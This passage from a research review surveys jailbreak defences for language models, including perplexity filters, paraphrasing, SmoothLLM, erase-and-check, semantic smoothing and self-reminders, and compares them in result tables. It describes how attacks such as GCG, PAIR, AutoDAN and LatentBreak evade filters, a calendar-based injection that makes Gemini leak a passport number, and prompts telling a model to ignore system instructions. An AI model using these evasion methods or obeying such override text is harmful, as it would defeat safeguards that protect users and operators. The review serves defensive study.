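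### Long templates and the sliding window

The other AutoDAN, a genetic algorithm, evolves hand-written jailbreak templates that are fluent but very long. It benefits from the averaging shown in the worked example, as random search does with its template.

*LatentBreak* (Mura, Piras and colleagues, 2025) showed how much this matters by comparing three filters on the same attacks. One averaged perplexity over the whole prompt, and the other two slid a 10-token window along it one token at a time. The researchers set each filter's threshold to flag 0.5% of 600 harmless prompts. The table gives the share of 159 HarmBench requests for which an attack against Vicuna-13B both succeeded and passed the filter.

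| Attack | No filter | Whole-prompt average | Window, scored by Vicuna | Window, scored by a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random search | 85% | 85% | 66% | 3% |
| AutoDAN (genetic) | 89% | 89% | 89% | 0% |
| PAIR | 66% | – | – | 19% |
| TAP | 70% | – | – | 15% |
| LatentBreak | 75% | 64% | 73% | 67% |

Against the two template attacks, averaging perplexity over the whole prompt was useless. A typical template had about 500 tokens and a typical suffix had about 25, close to the proportions in the worked example. Mura and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations, which used whole-prompt averages or no filter, underestimated perplexity filters.

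The choice of scoring model mattered as much as the window. When the target model was also the scoring model, the window stopped random search completely on Mistral-7B but had no effect on Qwen-7B. The separate scoring model nearly eliminated the attack on both. Boreiko and colleagues had criticised perplexity filters because scores from different language models aren't comparable and are hard to interpret.

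It is less clear why the separate scorer caught AutoDAN's fluent templates. The scorer was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and that extra safety training may have raised its perplexity on jailbreak templates in particular. If so, the filter was detecting more than odd wording. But it let plain harmful requests through, so it was not simply detecting harmful subjects.

PAIR's fall from 66% to 19% also qualifies the earlier result that the filter hardly affected it. Mura and colleagues attribute the fall to PAIR's wordy prompts, which were about six times as long as the original requests and contained local spikes in perplexity. The attacker model got no feedback from the filter, so it was not steered away from such spikes. The low false-positive rate is also uncertain, because only about three of the 600 harmless prompts lie above the threshold. A set with more code or misspellings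 could give a very different rate.

The last row is the paper's own attack, LatentBreak, which keeps the prompt short by replacing words in the original request with synonyms suggested by GPT-4o-mini. It keeps a replacement only if the target's internal representation of the prompt moves closer to the average for harmless prompts and a model acting as judge classifies the meaning as unchanged. The attack needs access to the target's internal state, so it works only on open models. On most of the models tested, it lengthened the request by no more than a third.

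The filter reduced LatentBreak's success rate only slightly, but LatentBreak was often a weak attack even without it. On Llama 3 8B, LatentBreak succeeded 28% of the time without a filter and 24% with one, while random search fell from 91% to zero. On gpt-oss-20b, LatentBreak fell from 11% to 9%. A good windowed filter can therefore still help by blocking the attacks that work best on an undefended model. How much it helps depends on whether attackers can adapt those attacks to it. LatentBreak and the genetic AutoDAN were both designed to evade perplexity filters, but none of the attacks was tuned against this particular one.

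Researchers are also trying to make better use of the scores of individual tokens. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* marks individual suspicious tokens, taking their neighbours into account. Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a sustained rise in the model's uncertainty about the next token instead of the highest spike. Their detector keeps a running total of how far this uncertainty exceeds its normal level. A single rare word raises the total only briefly, while a long adversarial suffix keeps raising it.

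### Google DeepMind's test on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested a perplexity filter on a commercial model, against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. The attacker hid text, called a trigger, in a calendar event to make Gemini reveal the user's passport number when the user asked for a summary. The filter scored only the retrieved text, and its threshold flagged 1% of harmless examples.

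The researchers ran three attacks on Gemini 2.0, once against the undefended model and once with the filter in place during the search. TAP and Actor Critic write readable triggers, while Beam Search adds a suffix of random tokens. The table gives the success rate of the best trigger each attack found.

| Attack | No filter | Filter, static attack | Filter, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 100% | 99.8% | 62.4% |
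| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 65.4% | 75.0% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 97.8% | 68.0% |

TAP's result is expected, because its text is readable. Beam Search's result is more surprising, because the filter should catch random tokens and did so in earlier tests on Gemini 1.5. In those tests, it detected 75% of Beam Search triggers on the smaller Flash model with no false alarms, and 68% on the Pro model with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A 20-token window did better than other sizes, catching 81% with no false alarms.

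Shi and colleagues note that results on the two Gemini generations often conflict and recommend testing each new model afresh. But the two tests also used different measures. The Gemini 1.5 figures are the share of triggers the filter detected, while the Gemini 2.0 figures are the success rate of the single best trigger. A filter that detects 15 of 20 triggers still misses five, and one of those may work almost every time.

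TAP and Beam Search did worse when they searched with the filter in place. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defended model gives the search a poorer signal, even when it remains vulnerable. The lower figures in the last column are not evidence of better protection, because an attacker could ignore the filter during the search and use the static triggers, which worked on nearly every attempt.

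## Rewriting or randomly altering the prompt

A GCG or random-search suffix usually depends on its exact tokens, whereas an ordinary request keeps its meaning if someone rewords it or mistypes a letter. Some defences from 2023 exploit this difference by changing every prompt before the model answers, which should break a suffix but leave the request readable. The model still has to refuse the harmful request, so these defences help little if its safety training is weak.

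### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens and gave the target only the paraphrase. They used the same GCG suffixes as in their perplexity tests.

| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, paraphrased | Plain request, no suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco-7B | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca-7B | 96% | 88% | 95% |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing the prompt removed nearly all the benefit of the suffix. Alpaca had little safety training and complied with almost every request even without a suffix. Its attack success rate fell slightly because GPT-3.5 sometimes refused to paraphrase a harmful request, and Alpaca received the refusal instead. An attacker therefore has to get past the paraphraser's safety training as well as the target's.

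Paraphrasing reduced the quality of answers to harmless instructions by about 10% on Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% on Guanaco. Some of the loss probably occurred because GPT-3.5 sometimes answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. Paraphrasing only the prompts that a perplexity filter flags would limit the loss.

An attacker who has the paraphraser's weights can also attack the paraphraser. The attacker first finds a suffix that jailbreaks the target, then searches for a prompt that makes the paraphraser output that suffix. Jain and colleagues tried the second step using GCG, with Llama-2-7B-Chat as the paraphraser, and the model returned all ten tokens of the adversarial string correctly. This single example doesn't establish a success rate, but it shows that an optimiser can make a paraphraser copy gibberish. The attack would be harder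 if the defender kept the paraphraser secret.

Paraphrasers also don't always discard the suffix. Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 GCG prompts and sorted the results by hand. Vicuna removed the suffix from only 17 and turned it into a readable instruction in the others, such as "write in verse", "write this as test code" or "use a cheerful tone".

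Ji and colleagues added two different GCG suffixes to the same request, paraphrased both prompts, and showed people the paraphrases with the model's answer to one of the original prompts. People matched the answer to the right paraphrase 74% of the time; guessing would give 50%. Some suffixes evidently have a meaning that the model acts on, and a paraphrase can preserve it. In the same study, paraphrasing still left GCG with a 20% success rate on Vicuna-13B, down from 100%.

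### Retokenisation

A milder defence changes only how the text is split into tokens. Many tokenisers start from single characters and merge pairs according to a fixed list, so that common words end up as one token. BPE-dropout skips a random share of these merges, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but the model no longer receives the token sequence that GCG optimised.

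Skipping 40% of the merges worked best for Jain and colleagues on Vicuna and Guanaco.

| Model | GCG, normal tokens | GCG, 40% skipped | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, 40% skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco-7B | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

Retokenising the prompt by skipping merges was much less effective than paraphrasing, and it made Vicuna comply more often with plain harmful requests. Jain and colleagues confirmed by hand that the answers were coherent. Models learn to read broken words because pretraining text is full of misspellings, but their refusal training uses normally tokenised requests. Wei and colleagues had called this kind of gap mismatched generalisation, and here the defence itself creates it. Jain and colleagues suggest also skipping merges during fine-tuning, so that the model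 learns to refuse requests in this form.

They also tried an adaptive attack that used a string of single characters separated by spaces, which left retokenisation few merges to skip. With retokenisation on, the attack succeeded 11% of the time on Vicuna, no better than a plain request, and 50% of the time on Guanaco, about the same as the original suffix. They had run the search without retokenisation, so a better-adapted attack might succeed more often.

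### SmoothLLM

One random change may miss the part of a suffix that matters. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, therefore make several altered copies and take a vote:

1. Make $N$ copies of the prompt and randomly alter $q$% of the characters in each. A swap replaces scattered characters, an insertion adds new ones, and a patch replaces a continuous stretch.
2. Have the target answer every copy.
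3. Have a judge decide whether each answer $R_j$ is a jailbreak.
4. Return a randomly chosen answer that agrees with the majority.

The vote is

$$V = \mathbf{1}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{JUDGE}(R_j) > \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

where $V = 1$ means that most answers are jailbreaks. SmoothLLM then returns one of the jailbreaks, which is odd for a defence that has just identified them. It makes more sense with a phrase-matching judge, which counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a jailbreak, including good answers to harmless questions.

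If each altered copy independently succeeds with probability $p$, the attack beats ten copies when at least six succeed:

$$\sum_{t=6}^{10} \binom{10}{t} p^t (1-p)^{10-t}$$

With two copies, both must succeed, because one out of two is not a majority.

| Chance that one altered copy succeeds | Attack beats 2 copies | Attack beats 10 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 30% | 9% | 5% |
| 50% | 25% | 38% |
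| 70% | 49% | 85% |
| 90% | 81% | 99.8% |

Taking a majority vote over altered copies of the prompt works very well against an attack that the alterations usually break. If the attack usually survives them, ten copies are worse than one, because the majority outvotes the occasional refusal.

Random character changes make GCG much less effective. With two copies of the prompt and 10% of characters swapped, its success rate fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna-13B and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. With more than six copies, swaps brought it below 1% on both models. Robey and colleagues also report near-zero rates for random search and AmpleGCG, the suffix generator. Their main charts slightly overstate the defence's performance because they show the best result over a range of values for the number of copies ($N$) and the percentage of characters changed ($q$).

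With four or fewer copies of the prompt, altering 20% of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured attack success rate than altering a smaller share. The model often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and phrase matching counted that reply as a jailbreak.

Filtering words with a dictionary gives much of the same protection against GCG with less computation. In another comparison, deleting words that weren't in a dictionary cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 58% to 10%, while SmoothLLM cut it to 1%. Deleting those words didn't help against PAIR, whose success rate stayed at 82%, while SmoothLLM reduced it to 47%.

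### The cost to ordinary users

SmoothLLM makes the model answer $N$ altered copies of every prompt, including harmless ones. Running the copies in parallel limits the delay. On an A100, Vicuna took 3.7 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.2 seconds with ten. Generating a GCG suffix takes the attacker far longer, but the defender has to run the extra computation for every query.

Random typos also lower accuracy on harmless prompts. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, patches covering 5% of the characters lowered Llama-2's score from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%, even with 20 copies. Swaps lowered the scores to 64.3% and 66.1%. On OpenBookQA, a four-choice science test, patches lowered Vicuna's score from 33.1% to 25.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

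Altering the prompt does more harm when the instructions are detailed. Ji and colleagues measured how often Vicuna met the specific requirements in a prompt, such as writing in lower case. SmoothLLM lowered this rate from 46.8% to 18.7% with swaps and to 29.2% with patches.

Robey and colleagues describe a variant that restores the lost quality by answering the original prompt unless every altered copy produces a jailbreak. As written, this would fail against GCG, because the model would refuse most of the altered copies and the system would then answer the original prompt with the attack intact. But the paper reports GCG success of 0% to 2% against the variant, so the experiment presumably used a different rule from the one described.

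### SmoothLLM against readable jailbreaks

Models can usually understand text with typos, so SmoothLLM should disrupt PAIR's prompts less than GCG's suffixes. The static tests in which a perplexity filter stopped GCG but not PAIR also included SmoothLLM, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters altered. SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 56% to 5%, and PAIR's from 88% to 39%. On GPT-4, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 48% to 25%.

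Chao and colleagues used the same settings in JailbreakBench, which also included a popular hand-written template and random search.

| Attack | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 80% → 4% | 3% → 0% | 47% → 0% | 4% → 4% |
| PAIR | 69% → 55% | 0% → 0% | 71% → 5% | 34% → 19% |
| Hand-written template | 90% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Random search | 89% → 68% | 90% → 0% | 93% → 4% | 78% → 56% |

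PAIR did better on the defended Vicuna in JailbreakBench than in the earlier test, possibly because different models judged the final answers. Llama Guard scored them in the earlier test, while Llama 3 70B scored them in JailbreakBench, where the defence used Llama Guard for its vote. Llama Guard had missed 61% of jailbreaks in a trial for the benchmark, so many could have passed the vote and still counted as successes.

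Random search's template never works alone on Llama-2, so breaking the suffix defeats the attack. Most of the attack survives on Vicuna and GPT-4, contrary to the near-zero success rates that Robey and colleagues reported. GPT-3.5 doesn't fit this explanation, because the template alone worked on it every time in Andriushchenko and colleagues' tests. Perhaps GPT-3.5 is more likely to refuse a harmful request when it is full of typos.

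All these tests were static, and Chao and colleagues point out that they give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive version of GCG, which was no stronger than the ordinary one. But it attacked a differentiable stand-in that averages over tokens instead of SmoothLLM itself, so the result is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attacks.

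### What the SmoothLLM certificate guarantees

SmoothLLM comes with a certificate, a formula for the probability that it stops an attack. The formula assumes that the suffix is $k$-unstable, meaning that the jailbreak fails whenever at least $k$ of the suffix's characters differ from the original, and succeeds otherwise.

Take a prompt of $L$ characters, $S$ of them in the suffix, and suppose that SmoothLLM swaps $c$ characters, of which $X$ land in the suffix. Ignoring the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character, one copy is safe with probability

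$$\alpha = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad \text{where } \Pr(X = i) = \binom{S}{i}\binom{L-S}{c-i} \Big/ \binom{L}{c}$$

(In this notation, the original paper prints $\binom{c}{i}$ instead of $\binom{S}{i}$, apparently by mistake.) The defence succeeds if at least half the copies are safe. The number of safe copies, $Y$, follows the same kind of binomial distribution as the vote worked out above, with $\alpha$ as the chance for each copy:

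$$\Pr(\text{defence succeeds}) = \Pr(Y \ge N/2), \qquad Y \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(N, \alpha)$$

For example, suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix. Altering 10% of the prompt means 24 changes, about ten of them in the suffix. If six changes are enough to break the suffix, one altered copy is safe about 98% of the time, and a vote of ten copies is almost certain to stop the attack.

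The calculation is sound, but real suffixes are not $k$-unstable. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, altered GCG suffixes character by character and found that success declined gradually and never reached zero. For swaps on Llama-2-7B, the success rate after $k$ changes was roughly

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$$

so about 1.3% remained however many characters they changed. They therefore assume only that a copy with at least $k$ changes still succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This lowers the guaranteed value of $\alpha$ to $1-\varepsilon$ times $\Pr(X \ge k)$. The original certificate is the special case $\varepsilon = 0$.

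To show how a company could use this, they set $\varepsilon$ at 5%. The fitted curve falls below 5% at six changes, so $k = 6$, and they suggest ten copies to guarantee a 95% chance of stopping the attack. In the 240-character example, $\alpha$ is then at least 93%, so by the same formula two copies would already give a 99.5% chance.

That figure is too optimistic to rely on, because the method estimates $\varepsilon$ from a curve averaged over many suffixes, while the certificate is valid only if the 5% limit holds for each suffix. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any small change and the other 95% always break. The average is still 5%, but no number of copies will stop the suffixes that survive, and an attacker can search for them. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume that the attacker does not adapt to the defence.

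Their measurements help explain the difference between GCG and PAIR. PAIR's success rate declined more slowly than GCG's as they changed more characters, and it levelled off at a higher value. If that value is above $\varepsilon$, no choice of $k$ satisfies the assumption. The curve must also be refitted for each model, attack and type of alteration, and they tested only 7-billion-parameter models.

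### Erase-and-check

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on adversarial suffixes being fragile. Its method, erase-and-check, runs a safety filter on the prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version.

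Suppose an attacker adds a three-token suffix to a harmful request. The third erasure recovers the bare request exactly, so if the filter flags that request, erase-and-check must block the attack. The content of the suffix makes no difference. For harmful requests $P$ and any suffix $s$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{filter}(P)\big]$$

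where each term is 1 for a flagged prompt and 0 otherwise. The guaranteed detection rate is therefore just the filter's accuracy on plain requests, which anyone can measure without running an attack. On AdvBench it was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a small language model that Kumar and colleagues had fine-tuned for the task.

The amount of computation depends on where the adversarial tokens might be. The last column gives rough counts for a 200-token prompt with up to 20 adversarial tokens in each block, or up to 20 in total if they are scattered.

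| Position of adversarial tokens | Growth in versions to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | $d$ | 20 |
| One block anywhere | $nd$ | 4,000 |
| Two blocks anywhere | $(nd)^2$ | 16 million |
| Scattered | $n^d$ | More than $10^{27}$ |

With DistilBERT on an A100, checking a prompt for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds, while checking for only six scattered tokens took 28 seconds.

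Checking more versions of a prompt also raises the risk of a false alarm. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, 21 checks would block 19% of harmless prompts. In practice, errors on versions of the same prompt overlap, and Kumar and colleagues found that at least 97% of 520 safe prompts written by ChatGPT passed. On standard benchmarks, however, Ji and colleagues found that erase-and-check cut Vicuna's instruction-following score from 46.8% to 22.9%, a drop they attribute to false alarms.

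A faster version checks a random 30% of the erasures. It has no guarantee, but it caught more than 90% of the suffixes that Kumar and colleagues had optimised with GCG to evade the DistilBERT filter. Without any erasures, the filter missed every 20-token suffix. A 30% sample includes the erasure that removes exactly the suffix only 30% of the time, so partial erasures must often have been enough to break the attack.

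In JailbreakBench, Chao and colleagues ran erase-and-check with Llama Guard as the filter, erasing at most 20 tokens. PAIR's success rate fell to 2% or less on every model, presumably because Llama Guard detected the harmful content in its prompts. GCG still succeeded on 17% of requests to Vicuna, which can happen despite the guarantee if the filter misses the request even without a suffix. Random search still succeeded on 8% to 25% of requests. Its standard suffix has 25 tokens, too many to erase completely, and removing the suffix would still leave the template.

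### Semantic smoothing

Ji and colleagues designed semantic smoothing to defend against readable attacks. It keeps SmoothLLM's vote but replaces the random typos with rewrites meant to preserve meaning. A language model can correct the prompt's spelling, change its verbs to the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate it, summarise it, paraphrase it or reformat it.

The right rewrite depends on the attack. Correcting the spelling disrupts a GCG suffix but barely changes a PAIR prompt. Summarising can remove the story around the request in a PAIR prompt, although the summary in the paper's example keeps both the fictional setting and the instruction to open with an agreeable phrase.

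Ji and colleagues therefore trained a small network to choose rewrites for each prompt. They rewarded it when the target model refused an attack or answered a harmless prompt correctly, and penalised it otherwise. The network learned to favour summarising and reformatting for attacks, and spelling and tense changes for harmless prompts, so in effect it had learned to recognise attacks.

The table shows the results on Vicuna-13B. For the adaptive attacks, PAIR and the genetic AutoDAN ran directly against the defended model. The last column is the instruction-following score on harmless prompts.

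| Defence | GCG, static | PAIR, static | AutoDAN, static | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN, adaptive | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 76% | 90% | 46.8% |
| Paraphrasing | 20% | 36% | 50% | 70% | 60% | 29.8% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 48% | 56% | 18.7% |
| Erase-and-check | 0% | 10% | 2% | 28% | 60% | 22.9% |
| Summarising only | 4% | 28% | 28% | 38% | 46% | 29.1% |
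| Learned choice of rewrites | 2% | 20% | 26% | 34% | 42% | 44.2% |

The learned version preserved quality far better than the others. Its training data included GCG and PAIR prompts and instructions from the same benchmark, which gave it an advantage in the static GCG and PAIR columns and in the last column. But it also did well on AutoDAN, which it had not trained on. On AlpacaEval, also absent from its training data, Vicuna scored 84.4% with the defence and 86.9% without it.

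The defences worked less well against adaptive attacks. PAIR still succeeded on about a third of requests and AutoDAN on more than two fifths. Paraphrasing hardly hindered PAIR once PAIR could see the defended model's answers. Erase-and-check stopped nearly every static AutoDAN prompt but only a third of the adaptive attack's successes. Each rate comes from only 50 requests, so small differences between defences are not reliable.

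### A retest on newer models

Pratap and colleagues tested these defences against their 100 readable jailbreaks on six open-weight models. Four of the models refused every single-turn prompt even without a defence, so most of the evidence comes from Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

| Model | No defence | SmoothLLM | Erase-and-check | Semantic smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14B) | 24% | 38% | 20% | 32% |
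| Granite 4.1 (30B) | 56% | 49% | 43% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 0% | 4% | 11% | 1.5% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 13.2% | 16.0% |

None of the three meaningfully lowered the average. Erasing more of the prompt didn't help either, because the filter classified every shortened version of a prompt the same way, as one would expect for jailbreaks with no suffix to remove.

Pratap and colleagues conclude that defences can make a model less safe, citing the rise on Phi-4 under SmoothLLM. The erase-and-check column casts doubt on this. As Kumar and colleagues designed it, erase-and-check can block a prompt but not change it, so it cannot make a model comply more often, yet DeepSeek's rate rose from 0% to 11%. Variation between runs, or something in the set-up, must be able to shift results that much, and the 14-point rise on Phi-4 is only slightly larger.

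A fourth method, self-denoised smoothing, hides 30% of the prompt's tokens, has the model fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies. It did better on Granite, cutting the attack success rate from 56% to 28%, but the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 36%.

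## Self-reminders in the system prompt

A self-reminder leaves the user's message intact and surrounds it with instructions from the operator. Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, put one short instruction before the message and another after it. The first tells ChatGPT to answer responsibly and avoid harmful or misleading content, and the second repeats this. The defence needs no training or access to the model's weights. It adds only a few dozen tokens to each prompt, whereas checking the answer afterwards takes another model call.

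The idea came partly from the jailbreaks. Of the 58 hand-written prompts in the study, 57 gave ChatGPT a character who is free of the usual rules. Xie and colleagues reasoned that if a user can put the model into a "mode" by describing one, the operator can too, and that a mode set in the outermost layer of the prompt should be harder to override with text inside it. They also drew on psychology, which describes how people use notes and other cues to keep to an intended behaviour. The defence could work even if models don't resemble people in this way, because a model trained to follow instructions may treat the reminder as another instruction.

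### The 2023 test

Xie and colleagues started with 76 jailbreak prompts listed on a sharing site. They dropped two that needed manual editing for each task, then kept the 58 that succeeded more than 20% of the time on undefended ChatGPT. They combined each prompt with each of ten malicious instructions, some asking for misinformation and others for things like scam emails or malware, and ran the resulting 580 test messages five times. Two automatic methods judged the answers, and people checked the cases where the methods disagreed.

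| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, March 2023) | 67.2% | 19.3% | 71% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 20.0% | 4.7% | 77% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 14.2% | 5.0% | 65% |
| Vicuna-13B | 86.7% | 69.6% | 20% |

Xie and colleagues selected prompts that already worked on ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's attack success rate without the defence is higher than it would be on a random sample of jailbreaks. Relative reductions are therefore a fairer way to compare models than drops in percentage points.

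The reminder worked less well against requests for misinformation than against openly criminal requests, perhaps because words like "blackmail" make criminal requests easier to recognise. The jailbreak prompts that still worked tended to give very detailed instructions or to forbid the warnings that a successful defence would produce.

### Why Vicuna gained least

Xie and colleagues' explanation is that a reminder can only draw on values the model learned in training, and Vicuna's developers had not emphasised safety. This is a little too simple, because Vicuna-7B complied with few plain harmful requests in Jain and colleagues' tests. It had learned to refuse, but not reliably enough to withstand role-play.

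Vicuna may also have been worse at following the operator's instructions, though general ability does not seem to have been the obstacle. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, tested self-reminders on three sizes of Vicuna, and the largest model gained least. The reminder lowered the attack success rate by 14 percentage points on the 7-billion-parameter model, 13 on the 13-billion one and 12 on the 33-billion one. A more explicit defensive prompt worked much better on the larger models, so they could follow a defence that specified exactly what to do. A general appeal to be responsible may have little effect on a model that has had little training in what responsible answers look like.

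### Wording and position

Using both reminders worked better than using either alone, and the one before the message helped more than the one after it. Xie and colleagues suggest the first reminder helped more because prompts in the training data often establish the model's role at the start.

They also tried a warning tone and a praising tone. All the versions worked, with praise slightly ahead.

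The best optimised reminder reduced the success rate of attacks on ChatGPT substantially more than the hand-written one did. ChatGPT wrote five pairs of reminders, and GPT-4 then revised these and the hand-written pair for up to ten rounds. In each round, GPT-4 looked at five jailbreaks that had succeeded, suggested why they had worked, and rewrote the reminder. These jailbreaks came from a separate set of 370 messages, so the reminders were not tuned to the test messages.

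### Ordinary tasks and private data

Xie and colleagues tested the reminder for side effects on twelve standard language tasks, including summarising, translation and judging whether two sentences mean the same. Most scores moved by less than two points, and some of them rose. The largest drop was on MNLI, where the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. ChatGPT's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.0% on this task. With the reminder, it gave more reasons for its answers and seemed more inclined to choose the cautious "neutral" option.

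None of these tests includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process, so they could not show whether the reminder makes a model refuse too often.

A further experiment tested the reminder against attempts to extract email addresses that ChatGPT might have memorised from the Enron corpus, a public collection of a company's emails. With an ordinary jailbreak prompt, ChatGPT gave an address for 62.6% of the people with Enron accounts, and the reminder reduced this to 21.0%. A multistep attack, which inserted a made-up reply accepting the jailbreak before asking for the address, was much harder to stop. With the reminder, it still got an address 80.0% of the time, down from 93.2%, though only 46.4% of attempts produced the correct one. The made-up reply probably works much like a prefilled opening, since the text already shows the model agreeing.

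### Telling the model to ignore the reminder

To test whether attackers could get around the defence, Xie and colleagues wrote two prompts that wrapped a jailbreak in an extra layer telling ChatGPT to ignore any system instructions outside that layer. They found that the reminder generally withstood both.

This test was weak because the researchers wrote both prompts by hand and did not search for better ones. There is reason to expect that a search would help, since the two prompts asked for much the same thing but had different success rates. PAIR and random search both exploit such differences. Random search broke the Llama-2 models despite Meta's safety-focused system prompt, which works the same way as a self-reminder but comes only before the user's message.

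### Adding examples of refusals

An operator can also show the model examples of refusals. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, before the user's message, a method they call in-context defence. It reduced the success rate of transferred GCG suffixes on Llama-2 from 21% to 0%.

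The same paper uses the idea in reverse, as an attack that shows the model examples of harmful compliance. It succeeded on 81% of AdvBench requests to GPT-4. To explain both effects, the researchers treat a model as a mixture of a harmful source of answers, with weight $\lambda$, and a safe one, with weight $1-\lambda$. Each refusal in the prompt is evidence that the safe source is at work. To bring the risk within $\varepsilon$ of the safe source's, it is enough to have

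$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

examples, where $\Delta$ measures how clearly one example distinguishes the two sources. For the attack, $\lambda$ replaces $1-\lambda$.

With invented values of $\Delta = 2$, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, for a model that rarely gives harmful answers, the defence needs only two refusals, while the attack needs five harmful examples. This agrees with the small number of refusals used in the experiments. But the formula describes plain harmful requests, and a jailbreak presumably works by making the harmful source more likely. If it raises $\lambda$ to 0.99, the defence needs five refusals. An attacker can also fill the message with harmful examples that outweigh the operator's text. *PANDAS* (2025), which studied such long prompts, found that self-reminders became less effective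 as the number of harmful examples grew.

Newer tests of adding example refusals to the system prompt have given mixed results. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares two system prompts on AdvBench requests combined with six hand-written jailbreaks. One prompt describes the model as a safe assistant, and the other makes safe answers its task. Both were then tested with three example refusals added. The table gives the share of safe answers.

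| Model | No defence | Safe-assistant prompt | With refusals | Safe-task prompt | With refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 86.5% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 92.7% | 92.8% |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 79.0% | 94.6% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.6% | 98.8% | 96.9% | 93.1% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 52.0% | 90.8% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 61.5% |

One or two sentences in the system prompt helped every model, most of all Qwen3-8B in thinking mode, where the model reasons in writing before it answers. Adding example refusals then undid much of that gain. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen a prompt about the model's role but distract from one about its task. The evidence that examples strengthen the role prompt is weak, because they also slightly lowered its safety, by 0.9 points on average across all the models and four benchmarks. The study also tested only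 one wording of each prompt, so the difference could come from the wording rather than the type of prompt.

### Stating that safety comes first

Zhang, Yang and colleagues objected that a self-reminder tells the model that safety matters but not what to do when safety conflicts with helpfulness, as it does in many jailbreaks. Their method, goal prioritisation, instructs the model to put safety first and gives two examples, a harmless question with an answer and a harmful one with a refusal. Before replying, the model must also write a short analysis of whether an answer would break this rule. The operator can hide the analysis from the user.

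The test set combined 50 jailbreak prompts with 20 harmful questions. Most of the prompts were role-play and similar tricks, but four used GCG-style suffixes. A trained classifier labelled the answers.

| Model | No defence | Self-reminder | Goal prioritisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (June 2023) | 66.4% | 28.1% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 48.3% | 7.2% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 57.8% | 43.7% | 35.0% |
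| Vicuna-13B | 64.5% | 51.6% | 20.8% |
| Vicuna-33B | 68.2% | 56.3% | 19.2% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 22.2% | 10.3% | 3.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 21.0% | 4.8% | 2.5% |

Goal prioritisation did better than the simple reminder on every model. Against the suffixes alone, the reminder was nearly as good on ChatGPT, where it cut attack success from 41.2% to 6.2% and goal prioritisation cut it to 5.0%. Goal prioritisation's extra instructions helped most against role-play.

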